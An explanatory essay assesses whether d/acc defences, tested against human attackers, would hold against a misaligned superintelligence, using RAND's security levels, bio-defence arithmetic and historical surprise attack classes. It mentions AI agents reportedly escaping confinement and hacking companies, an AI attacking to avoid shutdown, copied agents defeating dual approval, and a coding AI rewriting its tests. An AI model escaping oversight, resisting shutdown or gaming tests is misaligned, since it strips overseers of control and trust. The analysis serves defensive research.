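# Why defences built against human attackers may fail against a superintelligent adversary

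## The objection and the defence programme it is aimed at

Defensive accelerationism, usually written d/acc, is a strategy for making the world safer by speeding up technologies that protect people relative to technologies that harm them. Vitalik Buterin named the strategy in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly), and the strategy reflects that background by favouring protection that people can run themselves over protection that a government or company provides.

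One objection to d/acc is that its defences might not stop a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Engineers design protective technology with human attackers in mind and test it with methods those attackers already use. Even a defence that has stopped every person who tried to break it might fail if a superintelligence devises an attack that no person has tried.

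### What d/acc would build

When Buterin wrote the 2023 essay, effective accelerationists ("e/acc") wanted to speed up nearly all technology, while many people who feared AI wanted to slow it down or put it under a single authority. Buterin argued that direction matters as well as speed. The "d" in "d/acc" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy, and also for "differential". The last comes from differential technology development, an older idea in the effective altruist literature that people should promote inventions that favour defenders and discourage those that favour attackers.

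The essay sorts defences into four kinds, two of which are physical and differ in scale. At the large scale, Buterin cares less about missile shields than about infrastructure that keeps working when the systems around it fail, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast or radiation. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he asked for the equivalent in electricity and food, such as solar power for every home and village.

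At the small scale, which is biology, the goal is a world that can get from the start of an outbreak to a locally made vaccine within a month, with sewage monitoring to spot the pathogen early and filters or ultraviolet lamps to clean indoor air in the meantime. For 80,000 Hours, Buterin considered an engineered plague that kills 45% of those it infects, with each patient infecting 18 others. He guessed that if filtration cleared the virus from a room in a minute instead of an hour, each patient might infect nine or fewer, even before anyone noticed the outbreak. The disease would still spread explosively at nine infections per patient, so filters only help in combination with the other measures.

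The two digital kinds of defence differ in how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. In cyber-defence, they can agree that someone breaking into a wallet is a thief. Buterin's examples include phone chips that stay secure when the rest of the phone is compromised, operating systems hardened against intrusion, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove a statement ("I am a citizen of this country") without revealing anything else. Information defence covers scams, fakes and misinformation, where agreement is harder. The model case is Community Notes on X, which attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of the correction.

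Buterin insists on decentralisation partly for political reasons. He argues that when attackers have the advantage, people look for a protector, who then tends to stay in power. Switzerland could keep a weak central government because its mountains made it hard to invade, while no such government survived on the open Eurasian steppe, where attack was easy. A central authority may also get things wrong. In *d/acc*, a follow-up written a year later, Buterin (2025) points to the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He wants tools that work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

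He also cites nine polls he ran on social media. In each one, a majority preferred a ten-year delay of advanced AI to a monopoly over it. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) pointed out that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are likely to dislike central control, so the polls are little evidence of what anyone else prefers.

### Where Buterin himself thinks defence falls short

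After listing the four kinds of defence in 2023, Buterin turned to superintelligence as a problem they did not yet address. He wrote that someone would eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, and that "no combination of humans using tools with their hands" could hold its own against it. At the time, he proposed bringing humans and machines closer together, starting with brain-computer interfaces.

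By January 2025, Buterin was responding to a different criticism, the one he found most compelling. It was that all these defences could be built in half a century, but the world might have only three years until human-level AI and three more until superintelligence. He responded with two proposals.

One proposed defence is legal liability for damage that AI causes. Users would be primarily liable, and deployers and developers, who have more money, would cover what users could not pay. Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks might also be liable, which would give everyone who runs a laboratory or a data centre a financial reason to secure it.

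Buterin's other proposal, for use if liability seemed too weak, is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would carry a trusted chip that lets it keep running only with three signatures a week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work on every device, so nobody could keep one machine running without authorising all of them. Buterin called both proposals stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today.

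Buterin's confidence in a pause seems to have fallen since. In November 2026, Dobler reported in *Vitalik Buterin warnt* that Buterin now considers trying to slow AI hopeless. Later that month, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin objected to plans in which one well-meaning laboratory races ahead of the others for the sake of safety. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), his alternative combines public access to AI models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. If a pause is not an option, safety depends more on the defences.

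In the 2025 essay, the attacker is a superintelligence. Buterin describes three ways an AI could take over the world and matches each with a defence: it hacks our computers (cyber-defence), it creates a "super-plague" (biological defence), or it persuades us to trust it or to distrust one another (information defence). These are largely the same technologies as in 2023, when most of the attackers he discussed were thieves, scammers, governments and people who might engineer a virus. Matching a defence to each route does not show that defences suited to those attackers would work against a superintelligence.

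This objection would apply even if every item on Buterin's list were finished and installed. Critics who worry about timelines make a separate objection, that the defences will not be ready in time.

### The terms of the argument

Three terms from computer security also apply to the other kinds of defence. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use, such as a photo viewer's failure to check how long a picture's title is. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, such as a picture whose title is so long that it spills into neighbouring memory and gives the attacker control of the program. The flaw is a zero-day if attackers can use it before the defender has a fix, for instance because a spy agency found it and told nobody.

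An attack class is a family of attacks that share one mechanism. The doctored picture is a buffer overflow, a class of attacks that write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. The viewer's developer can guard against the whole class, without ever seeing this picture, by switching to a programming language that checks lengths automatically. But that switch doesn't stop an attacker from working out a password from the amount of electricity the computer draws. That attack belongs to another class, and a developer who has never heard of that class has no reason to prepare for it.

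A threat model is a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and can do. Disk encryption, for example, typically assumes a thief who has the laptop but not the password. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. For example, a coding system that is supposed to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead. A single system that outperformed the leading cryptographers at cryptography and the leading virologists at virology would be an example of superintelligence. The adversary in the objection is both misaligned and superintelligent.

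### The argument in four premises

The objection can then be set out like this:

1. People build and test defences against attack classes they know about and attackers of roughly human ability.
2. A superintelligence would find attack classes outside that set.
3. One route that nobody has blocked can be enough for it to succeed.
4. Defenders could not find that route and close it in time.

If all four hold for some defence, then passing every available test is weak evidence that the defence would survive a superintelligence.

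The first premise fits some defences better than others. Some cryptocurrency wallets block websites on a list of known scams, which protects users only from scams already identified. Sewage monitoring is similar. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that detectors already tuned to Covid would catch a modified Covid far more easily than an arbitrary new plague. By contrast, a good air filter removes airborne particles whoever designed them, and a mathematical proof about a program can cover every possible input, including ones nobody has thought of. Showing that a defence's guarantee does not depend at all on the attacker's methods would weaken the premise for that defence.

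The obvious evidence for the second premise is historical. If new attack classes have repeatedly surprised experts, more probably remain. The premise would also gain support if AI systems began to find new classes themselves. On 3 December, as US agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid change of encryption methods, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *AI #197* (2026) that AI will break things "in ways you were not considering in advance". That is a forecast, though, and an unexpected result can still come from a familiar class of attack. Some theorists go further and argue that people cannot hold all of a smarter agent's possible strategies in mind, which they call cognitive uncontainability. If they are right, no list of attack classes could ever be known to be complete. The premise would be weaker if long searches by strong AI systems turned up only familiar kinds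 of flaw, or if a system were so simple that its designers could list every way into it.

Whether one open route is enough for an attacker depends on what it gives access to. For example, a thief who obtains the only key to a wallet can empty it. Buterin's three routes to takeover make the premise look plausible, since an attacker that finds computers and biology well defended can still try persuasion. Nielsen describes a worse possibility in which there are "recipes for ruin", technologies that threaten civilisation and are trivial to make once people know how. A superintelligence would presumably be good at learning such recipes, if they exist. If they do, Nielsen thinks d/acc is a good start but does not address the main long-run problem of how to avoid learning them.

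However, many attacks need a chain of steps, any of which can fail or give the attacker away. Some defences also limit damage without having to prevent the attack. For example, a house with its own solar panels can keep its lights on no matter what took down the grid.

The fourth premise is about time, and Buterin has a real counterargument to it, at least for software. He asked 80,000 Hours' listeners to imagine "infinitely capable bug finders" that anyone can use. Every developer would run one before releasing any code, so the likely endpoint is code with no bugs left for attackers to find with the same tool. This works if defenders have a tool as good as the attacker's and use it first. It applies much less to a superintelligence facing defenders who have only weaker systems, although Buterin has since argued, in reply to the AI 2027 takeover scenario, that defenders would have capable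 AI too.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that people are harder to repair than programs. A machine that finds a flaw in software can also help fix it almost at once, but nobody can rewrite everyone's genes in response to a flaw it finds in the human body. The fourth premise should therefore be stronger in biology than in computing, and measuring how long defenders take to fix a flaw everywhere after discovering it would help to settle how strong it is.

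The objection requires all its premises to be true of the same defence. The first premise is largely untrue of air filtration against airborne germs, but an attacker could use something else. Buterin raised this problem himself in the interview, asking how anyone would start defending against advanced nanotechnology.

### Two versions of the conclusion

People who make this objection may mean one of two things. The strong version is that no defence can hold against a superintelligence. The moderate version is that defences may hold, but for an unknown time, and nobody can certify them in advance.

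The strong version is very hard to establish because a single lasting exception would refute it. The last three premises must be true of every defence, including any that rest on physical or mathematical limits, which greater intelligence cannot overcome. For example, a superintelligence could not beat a child who plays noughts and crosses correctly, because correct play always secures at least a draw. It is still unclear how many real defences offer a similar guarantee.

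The moderate version requires only that defenders be unable to show that the premises are false in their case, and defenders are often in that position. It is compatible with building everything on Buterin's list. A defence that lasts an unknown time may still last long enough to matter, and Buterin thinks that a year of emergency effort can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Under the moderate version, however, a long record of repelled human attacks does not prove safety against something much smarter.

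Today's AI systems bear on the objection only indirectly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since the book of that name argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. It recounts that by March 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation-state, that in May AI agents began to break out of their confinement inside OpenAI, and that by July they were hacking other companies. These events are evidence that AI systems are getting better at attacking, and that some of them attack without being asked to. But none of these systems is a superintelligence. A network that kept Mythos out has passed a harder test than most, but it has not been tested against the adversary that the objection describes. A break-in by Mythos doesn't support the strong version of the objection either, since a skilled human team might have managed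 the same one.

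## Listing what a defence assumes about its attacker

A defence works only against attackers who lack something needed to beat it, such as a key, a skill or enough time. Designers write some of these assumed limits into the threat model and leave out others, often because no attacker they know of has exceeded them. They can find the missing ones by imagining an attacker who gets through and asking what that attacker had that ordinary ones lack.

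A door lock with a four-digit code has 10,000 possible codes. A person who tries one every five seconds needs about 14 hours to get through them all, and someone will probably notice. A machine that entered a thousand codes a second would need ten seconds. The lock therefore depends on slow guessing, even if its designer never thought about speed. A lock that allows only five guesses a day removes that dependence, but it still depends on the attacker being unwilling to spend about five and a half years trying every code. Both locks also depend on the attacker having no other way in, such as an open window.

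Some designers write out their assumptions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a contest between an attacker and a defender of the financial system. It assumes a single, rational attacker who can read the defender's design, and a defender who knows the attacker's costs. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how much offensive ability AI gives such an attacker.

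### What limits human attackers

Nine properties cover most cases: the attacker's knowledge, skill, budget, numbers, speed, patience, fear of punishment, need for accomplices, and routes of attack.

Secrecy gives a system some protection because outsiders rarely know fully how it works. Cryptographers try not to rely on this. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. But an attacker might also learn things about a system that its designers don't know. A superintelligence might read everything published about the system's parts and combine the findings to identify a weakness that no person has noticed.

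Human skill is uneven. Hardly anyone is excellent at both designing chips and deceiving strangers, so an attack that needs both skills takes a team whose members have to find and trust one another. A superintelligence would have both skills, so any defence that works only because the right experts are unlikely to meet would not protect against it.

Attackers also have a budget, and defenders often aim only to make an attack cost more than it is worth. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026), which proposes decoy systems that waste an intruder's effort, warns that AI can make additional reasoning cheaper for attackers. AI does not have to be superintelligent to change the economics of an attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that automating even part of an attack can change which targets are worth attacking, though it acknowledges the opposing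 view that attackers will be slow to trust unreliable AI agents. A superintelligence would still have to buy, borrow or steal the computing power it needs.

Human attackers are limited in number and speed because experts take years to train and need sleep. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues point out in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that AI agents could work at machine speed, coordinate with copies of themselves and run thousands of equally capable probes in parallel. A security team that takes an hour to answer an alarm assumes that an intruder can't do much in that time. The AIs in the AI 2027 takeover scenario think at 2,400 times human speed, a figure Buterin quotes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). At that rate, an attacker could do 100 days of thinking in an hour.

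An AI's patience is harder to predict. Human attackers get bored, change jobs and answer to people who want results, so a company that deletes its security logs after a year will rarely lose track of one. An AI might wait much longer, or it might hurry more than a person would, for instance if it expected its developer to replace it soon.

Ordinary security relies heavily on fear of punishment. A camera deters thieves because it makes them easier to identify, and most people want to stay out of prison. A court can't imprison an AI, although an AI might still try to avoid getting caught if its developer would then shut it down. Buterin relies on deterrence when he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an already powerful AI from attacking. His argument assumes that the AI has something to lose and thinks waiting is safe. An AI that expects its developer to shut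 it down anyway might attack despite poor odds.

Large human plots need accomplices, any of whom may refuse to help or reveal the plan. Organisations exploit this by requiring two people to approve a dangerous action. Gekker and colleagues warn that this rule gives less protection when AI agents give both approvals, because agents with similar training are likely to share blind spots and fall for the same tricks. If both agents are copies of one misaligned AI, the second approval may add no protection.

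An AI can't use every route open to a human attacker, but it also has some that a person doesn't. Gekker and colleagues note that without human help, an AI agent can't plug in a USB device, follow an employee through a secure door or read a password in a notebook. A locked room may therefore be a better defence against an AI than against a burglar, provided that the AI can't send in a robot or a person it has hired or tricked. But an AI that a company uses internally has an insider's access and can act on an outsider's scale. Security teams can closely watch human insiders partly because there are few of them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) finds that insider-risk policies have yet to adapt to AI.

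### How RAND grades attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, contains one of the most detailed gradings of attackers. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. RAND sorted attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each. The definitions also appear in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on protecting research ideas.

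| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicate, disgruntled employee | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Intelligence agency on a standard operation | SL4 |
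| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Leading state on a top-priority operation | SL5 |

The budgets in the table are for a single operation, and states have far more people in total. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by two of the RAND report's authors, puts the number of attackers China employs directly at over 100,000.

To decide what each level requires, RAND's team listed 38 ways to steal weights, from attacking out-of-date software to bribery and military takeover. Experts helped score how feasible each one was for each category of attacker. Eight were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals could overlook them. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight, with the stored weights on a network that has no connection to the outside world.

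RAND's claims get weaker at higher security levels. It says a system at SL4 can "likely" stop most OC4 operations, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly make such a claim. In 2024 it also judged that no company could yet reach SL5. The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. More recently, the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the leading AI companies at roughly SL3.

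The top category, OC5, describes a very large human organisation. RAND combines money, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into one scale, on which each category has all the abilities of those beneath it. That is reasonable for states and criminals, since money buys most of the rest. But a misaligned AI might have no budget and no spies yet know more than OC5's thousand experts, and the scale has no place for that combination. Nevo, who led the RAND work, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will increasingly empower attackers with few resources, which is making even ordinary attackers harder to place on the scale.

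A route qualified for RAND's list if the team found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for secret use. A method nobody has thought of could not qualify. RAND acknowledges this and assumes that unknown methods exist, but a company can't test itself against a method missing from the list.

Finally, most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign government is trying to copy the weights in secret, and its feasibility scores take into account whether an attacker would accept the costs and risks. An AI trying to escape is already running on the servers being defended. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, therefore treats that case separately from RAND's levels. He asks how likely an AI is to run unmonitored work on its servers, to take over a whole cluster so that people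 can shut it down only by physically altering it, or to copy itself elsewhere.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) leave the same gap in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for reaching SL5. Their main adversary is still an attacker with a thousand experts and a billion dollars. They name misaligned AI as a distinct insider threat and say that defences against states would cover much of it, but they leave measures specific to AI for later versions. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said, "I think we cannot contain ASI" (artificial superintelligence), but added that strong containment could still gain time. RAND's levels remain just as useful against thieves, but "secure to SL5" is a claim about states, and a company would need a separate argument before applying it to a superintelligence.

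### Three layers against an airborne disease

Biological defences have threat models too, although people seldom write them down. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin estimates how much three measures could reduce the transmission of airborne disease. Cleaner air would cut it by a factor of 4, telling infected people immediately that they need to quarantine by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

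A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Estimates for measles, one of the most contagious diseases, usually run from 12 to 18. If the number starts at 15, the three layers together divide it by 18, which brings it down to about 0.8. The table shows what happens if one layer has no effect.

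| Layers that work | Transmission cut by | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 18 | 0.83 |
| All but the immune boost | 12 | 1.25 |
| All but early detection | 6 | 2.5 |
| All but cleaner air | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Every layer is necessary here. If 100 people have the disease and all the layers work, about 16 catch it in the tenth round of infection. Without early detection, the tenth round would infect more than 900,000, assuming enough people are still susceptible.

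The defence can also fail if one layer works only somewhat less well than assumed. Together, the layers must cut transmission by a factor of more than 15, and the estimated total is 18. If early detection cut transmission by a factor of 2.5 instead of 3, each patient would infect one other person on average and the outbreak would no longer shrink. Buterin's range for the total is "perhaps 10-20x", and at 10 the reproduction number would be 1.5. He offers these figures as rough estimates, calls his arguments speculative and thinks much better numbers are possible, which would leave more room for error.

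Multiplying the factors assumes that each layer removes the same share of transmission whatever the other layers are doing. It also assumes that the layers work as well against the next disease as against the diseases they were measured on. That is a fair guess for a natural disease, because it did not evolve to evade a detection network that didn't exist yet.

A defence's average effect is a poor guide when the attacker can choose the disease. Suppose that early detection cuts transmission by a factor of 3 on average, but by anything from 1 to 5 depending on the disease. A natural disease could fall anywhere in that range, but an attacker who knows how the detectors work would look for one at the bottom, where detection achieves nothing and the reproduction number is back at 2.5. The attacker could also choose a disease with a higher starting number. The hypothetical plague that Buterin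 described to 80,000 Hours, in which each patient infects 18 others, would still have a reproduction number of exactly 1 if all three layers worked perfectly.

The attacker's choice of disease is limited, because a disease that does well against one layer may do badly against another. The factor for cleaner air should also vary less from disease to disease than the factor for detection, because a filter doesn't have to recognise what it removes. Human groups might all be unable to find a disease that beats all three layers, but we can't tell from Buterin's multiplication whether a superintelligence could find one.

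Buterin states three conditions for these defences to succeed. The hostile AI must not control everyone responsible for physical security, must not be able to hack every other country's or city's defences at once, and must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first may or may not hold and argues that the other two are achievable. All three limit the AI's routes of attack, and none concerns biology. An AI that violated the second condition could switch off the detectors without changing the disease.

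### A checklist for any defence

The answer to each question should state the limit on the attacker and what enforces it. A limit that comes from physics or mathematics is more reliable than one that comes from how people usually behave.

1. What harm does the defence prevent, and by what other routes could an attacker cause the same harm?
2. Would it still work if the attacker knew the whole design?
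3. What skill or discovery would defeat it, and why does nobody have it now?
4. Would it hold if attempts cost almost nothing and thousands of attackers made them at once?
5. How quickly must the defenders react, and how long could an attacker wait before acting?
6. Does it block the attack, or only make the attacker easier to catch and punish?
7. Does the attack require helpers or physical presence, and could the attacker hire, deceive or copy its way around that?
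8. Did anyone measure its performance against an attacker who knew about the defence and chose the attack to beat it?
9. If it has several layers, which of them can fail without the whole defence failing?

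## Checking the record of attack classes nobody had planned for

RAND's list of ways to steal an AI model, like any threat model, could not include a method nobody had thought of. It therefore helps to know how often such methods have turned up in the past. Eight well-known cases, seven from computing and one from aviation, give some idea. In each, many people trusted a defence until they learned of a kind of attack that public threat models had left out.

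### Two attacks on the mathematics of ciphers

An IBM team developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The cipher scrambles a message in 16 rounds and mixes part of a secret key into each one. It had withstood every published attack by around 1990, when Biham and Shamir presented a new one in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. Their attack could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on an ordinary PC.

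Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages through the cipher, because nobody can follow the messages themselves without the key. If someone adds the same secret number to 20 and to 27, an observer can't know either result but does know that they differ by 7. The key cancels out in DES in a similar way, until the difference reaches the lookup tables that do much of the scrambling. These tables turn some differences into others more often than chance would. In one example, a particular result appears for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, when an even spread would give 2. With enough pairs of messages, an attacker can use such biases to work out the key.

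Coppersmith (1994), a member of IBM's design team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had already understood the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the team kept quiet, because the method worked against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage if it were published. Many outsiders suspected that the secrecy hid a deliberate weakness. But the best differential attack on all 16 rounds needed a machine holding the key to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choice, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, was less resistant, and cryptanalysts used early forms of the method against it in 1988 and 1990.

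SIKE, a cipher meant to withstand quantum computers, had no such hidden protection. It was based on a scheme that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Two people each take a secret walk through a huge network of mathematical objects called elliptic curves. Each publishes where the walk ended, plus some extra information that lets both of them reach the same final curve, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper would have to find one of the walks, and every known method took far too long.

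In *The Case for SIKE*, Costello (2021) celebrated "a decade unscathed" for the mathematical problem behind SIKE, a proposed quantum-resistant cipher. He belonged to the SIKE team and admitted a strong bias, but he reasonably argued that almost every other problem used in public-key cryptography had lost some security in its first ten years, while this one had lost none. The US standards agency NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition for quantum-resistant ciphers on 5 July 2022 (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*), and Castryck and Decru released their attack on 30 July. It broke the weakest version in 62 minutes and the strongest in just under a day, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*. It also solved a smaller version, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in less than five minutes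 (Sutherland, 2022, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*).

If a four-digit lock clicked at each correct digit, a thief would need at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. Castryck and Decru found that they could likewise guess a small part of a secret walk, use the extra information to check the guess, and move on to the next part. The check relies on a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997 about surfaces built from pairs of elliptic curves. Decru had been trying to extend the scheme when he got the idea for attacking it. Castryck told Quanta Magazine that working out the attack took a day or two once they realised that the theorem applied. Kristin Lauter had worked on both this kind of cryptography and these surfaces but had never thought of combining them.

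Nobody is likely to repair SIKE, because other researchers soon found more general versions of the attack. Fortunately, the break came before the scheme had become a standard.

### Secrets that leak from the machine

A side channel leaks information through a physical effect of computing, such as the time taken or the power drawn. In 1996, Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that the running time of an encryption program could reveal the whole key. Engineers had long known that side channels existed, but they might have expected running time to reveal very little, perhaps how many 1s the key contained.

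Programs for some ciphers go through the key one bit at a time and do an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. Some messages make that multiplication slower than others do. If the program tends to run slowly on those messages, the bit is probably 1, and the attacker can move on to the next bit. In a test with 250 timings per guess, Kocher identified the right guess 88% of the time. After a wrong guess, the link between slow multiplications and slow runs disappears from later measurements, so the attacker can notice the error.

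Adding random delays is a poor fix. Kocher calculated that a hundred times as much noise would raise the number of measurements needed from 1,000 to 10 million, a margin he thought too small. Making every operation take the same time is better but hard, since compilers and processors introduce variations. He preferred to have the program first combine each message with a secret random number, so that the attacker no longer knows what the program is calculating. This works well in practice, though Kocher acknowledged that he had not proved it secure.

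Three years later, *Differential Power Analysis*, by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, described a similar attack that measures electricity use. Designers often assumed that a bank card's chip did not reveal its calculations, but its power use varies slightly with the data it handles. The attacker records many encryptions, guesses a few bits of the key and sorts the recordings into two piles according to what the guess predicts. The piles' averages differ if the guess is right and look alike if it is wrong, because a wrong guess sorts the recordings effectively at random. This can work even when the difference is several times smaller than the usual variation between recordings. The equipment cost as little as $400, and the three researchers extracted keys from almost 50 products, including some quite unlike bank cards.

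Shielding and added noise force the attacker to collect more recordings, but they can't eliminate the leak. Kocher and colleagues recommended designing ciphers that tolerate some leakage, for example by changing the key before an attacker learns enough about it. They also reported that several vulnerable products had passed security reviews because the reviewers had analysed the measurements too crudely.

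Spectre and Meltdown, which several teams discovered independently and disclosed in January 2018, exploited side channels inside the processor. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next, starts on it early and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Designers had treated discarded work as if it had never happened, but it leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. Another program can detect these traces by timing its own access to memory, and so read data it has no permission to see.

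Most processors of the previous two decades had at least one of these flaws. Software updates largely fixed Meltdown by keeping the operating system's memory away from ordinary programs. Spectre was harder to fix, and researchers kept finding variants for years. Kocher, one of Spectre's discoverers, had warned in the 1996 paper that cache timing could reveal keys.

### Two assumptions about memory

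An attacker who uses a buffer overflow has to seize control of what the program does next and direct it to something harmful. In the early 2000s, this was usually code that the attacker had put into memory. Intel, AMD and Microsoft therefore introduced a rule that a program can write to a piece of memory or run it as code, but not both.

Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed that an attacker can get around the rule without adding any code, by stringing together short fragments of code that the program already contains. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Return-Oriented Programming*, found that one standard library contained enough fragments to carry out any computation.

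Roemer and colleagues acknowledge that attackers had been reusing existing code since 1997, before most of the protection existed, and that on most computers attackers could already reuse a little of it to switch the protection off. The full technique made a practical difference only where attackers couldn't do this, as on the iPhone and one type of voting machine. The first defences looked for the "return" instruction at the end of each fragment, so other researchers built a version of the attack that didn't use one. A stricter defence, control-flow integrity, checks that a program follows only the paths its code allows. Roemer and colleagues say it can provably prevent this kind of hijacking, though it slows programs somewhat.

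Rowhammer broke a more basic assumption, that reading one part of a computer's memory does not change another part. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can turn a 0 into a 1, or the reverse, in neighbouring rows. This happens because the cells sit so close together that they can disturb each other electrically. An ordinary program can therefore alter data that it isn't allowed to access.

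The team tested 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014. *RowHammer* (2016) reports that 110 of them had the problem, including every module from 2012 and 2013, and that no module from before 2010 did. Manufacturers had created the weakness by shrinking the memory cells.

Mutlu (2023), a member of the team that discovered Rowhammer, says in *Retrospective* that people in the industry knew of the problem in 2012. An academic conference rejected the team's paper in 2013. Google researchers built the first full attack in 2015. Manufacturers then announced a new generation of chips as free of Rowhammer, but Mutlu and others disproved the claim in 2020 by disturbing many rows at once. By 2023, about 10,000 accesses could be enough to flip a bit in an unprotected chip, and no repair was both efficient and completely secure. That year, Mutlu and colleagues also published a paper on RowPress,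 a second way of disturbing neighbouring cells.

### Hijackers who did not want to bargain

Before September 2001, US airline security assumed that hijackers had demands, such as money or the release of prisoners, and would keep their hostages alive to get them met. A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) spokesperson quoted in AVweb's *…Operational Mayhem* said that the agency's strategy called for negotiation. Nobody had hijacked a US aircraft for 15 years. The 9/11 Commission found that checkpoint metal detectors were set to detect items with at least as much metal as a small handgun, so a short blade could get through.

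The same spokesperson said that nobody had contemplated suicide hijackers. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored*, the commission found that aviation authorities had considered the possibility as early as 1998, judged it unlikely and concentrated on explosives.

People fixed part of the problem in less than a morning. Passengers on the fourth plane, Flight 93, learned by phone what had happened to the others and fought the hijackers. The plane crashed in a field, and the commission concluded that it would otherwise have reached the White House or the Capitol. Airlines later fitted reinforced cockpit doors, on the different assumption that any attacker would be in the cabin. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one of these doors to lock the captain out and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

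### How often a new class appears

The table puts the cases in order of public discovery.

| Case | What people believed | What they had overlooked | How long the weakness had existed | Who found it | How well the repair worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis, about 1990 | A cipher is strong if it resists all published attacks | Differences between messages can reveal the key | 13 years in DES since adoption | IBM by 1974, academics in 1988–90 | DES needed none, weaker ciphers needed replacing |
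| Timing attacks, 1996 | Running time reveals little | It can reveal the whole key | About 18 years in RSA, a widely used cipher | Kocher | Well, where programmers apply it |
| Power analysis, 1999 | A chip keeps its calculations private | Power use depends on the data | Since the first such chips | Kocher, Jaffe and Jun | Partly, because some leakage remains |
| Suicide hijacking, 2001 | Hijackers want to bargain | Some want to crash the plane | Decades | The attackers, though officials had considered it | Well against passengers, not against pilots |
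| Return-oriented programming, 2007 | Blocking an attacker's code is enough | Existing code can do the same work | Since the protection appeared | Shacham, building on work from 1997 | Well with the strictest defences |
| Rowhammer, 2014 | Reading memory changes nothing else | Cells disturb their neighbours | About 4 years | Manufacturers by 2012, then Kim and colleagues | Partly, after one failed repair |
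| Spectre and Meltdown, 2018 | Discarded work leaves no trace | It leaves traces in the cache | About 20 years | Several independent teams | Largely for Meltdown, partly for Spectre |
| Break of SIKE, 2022 | Ten years without progress suggest safety | A 1997 theorem makes partial guesses checkable | 11 years | Castryck and Decru | No repair |

The seven computing cases are just over five years apart on average. If new attack classes appear at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any given decade is about 85%.

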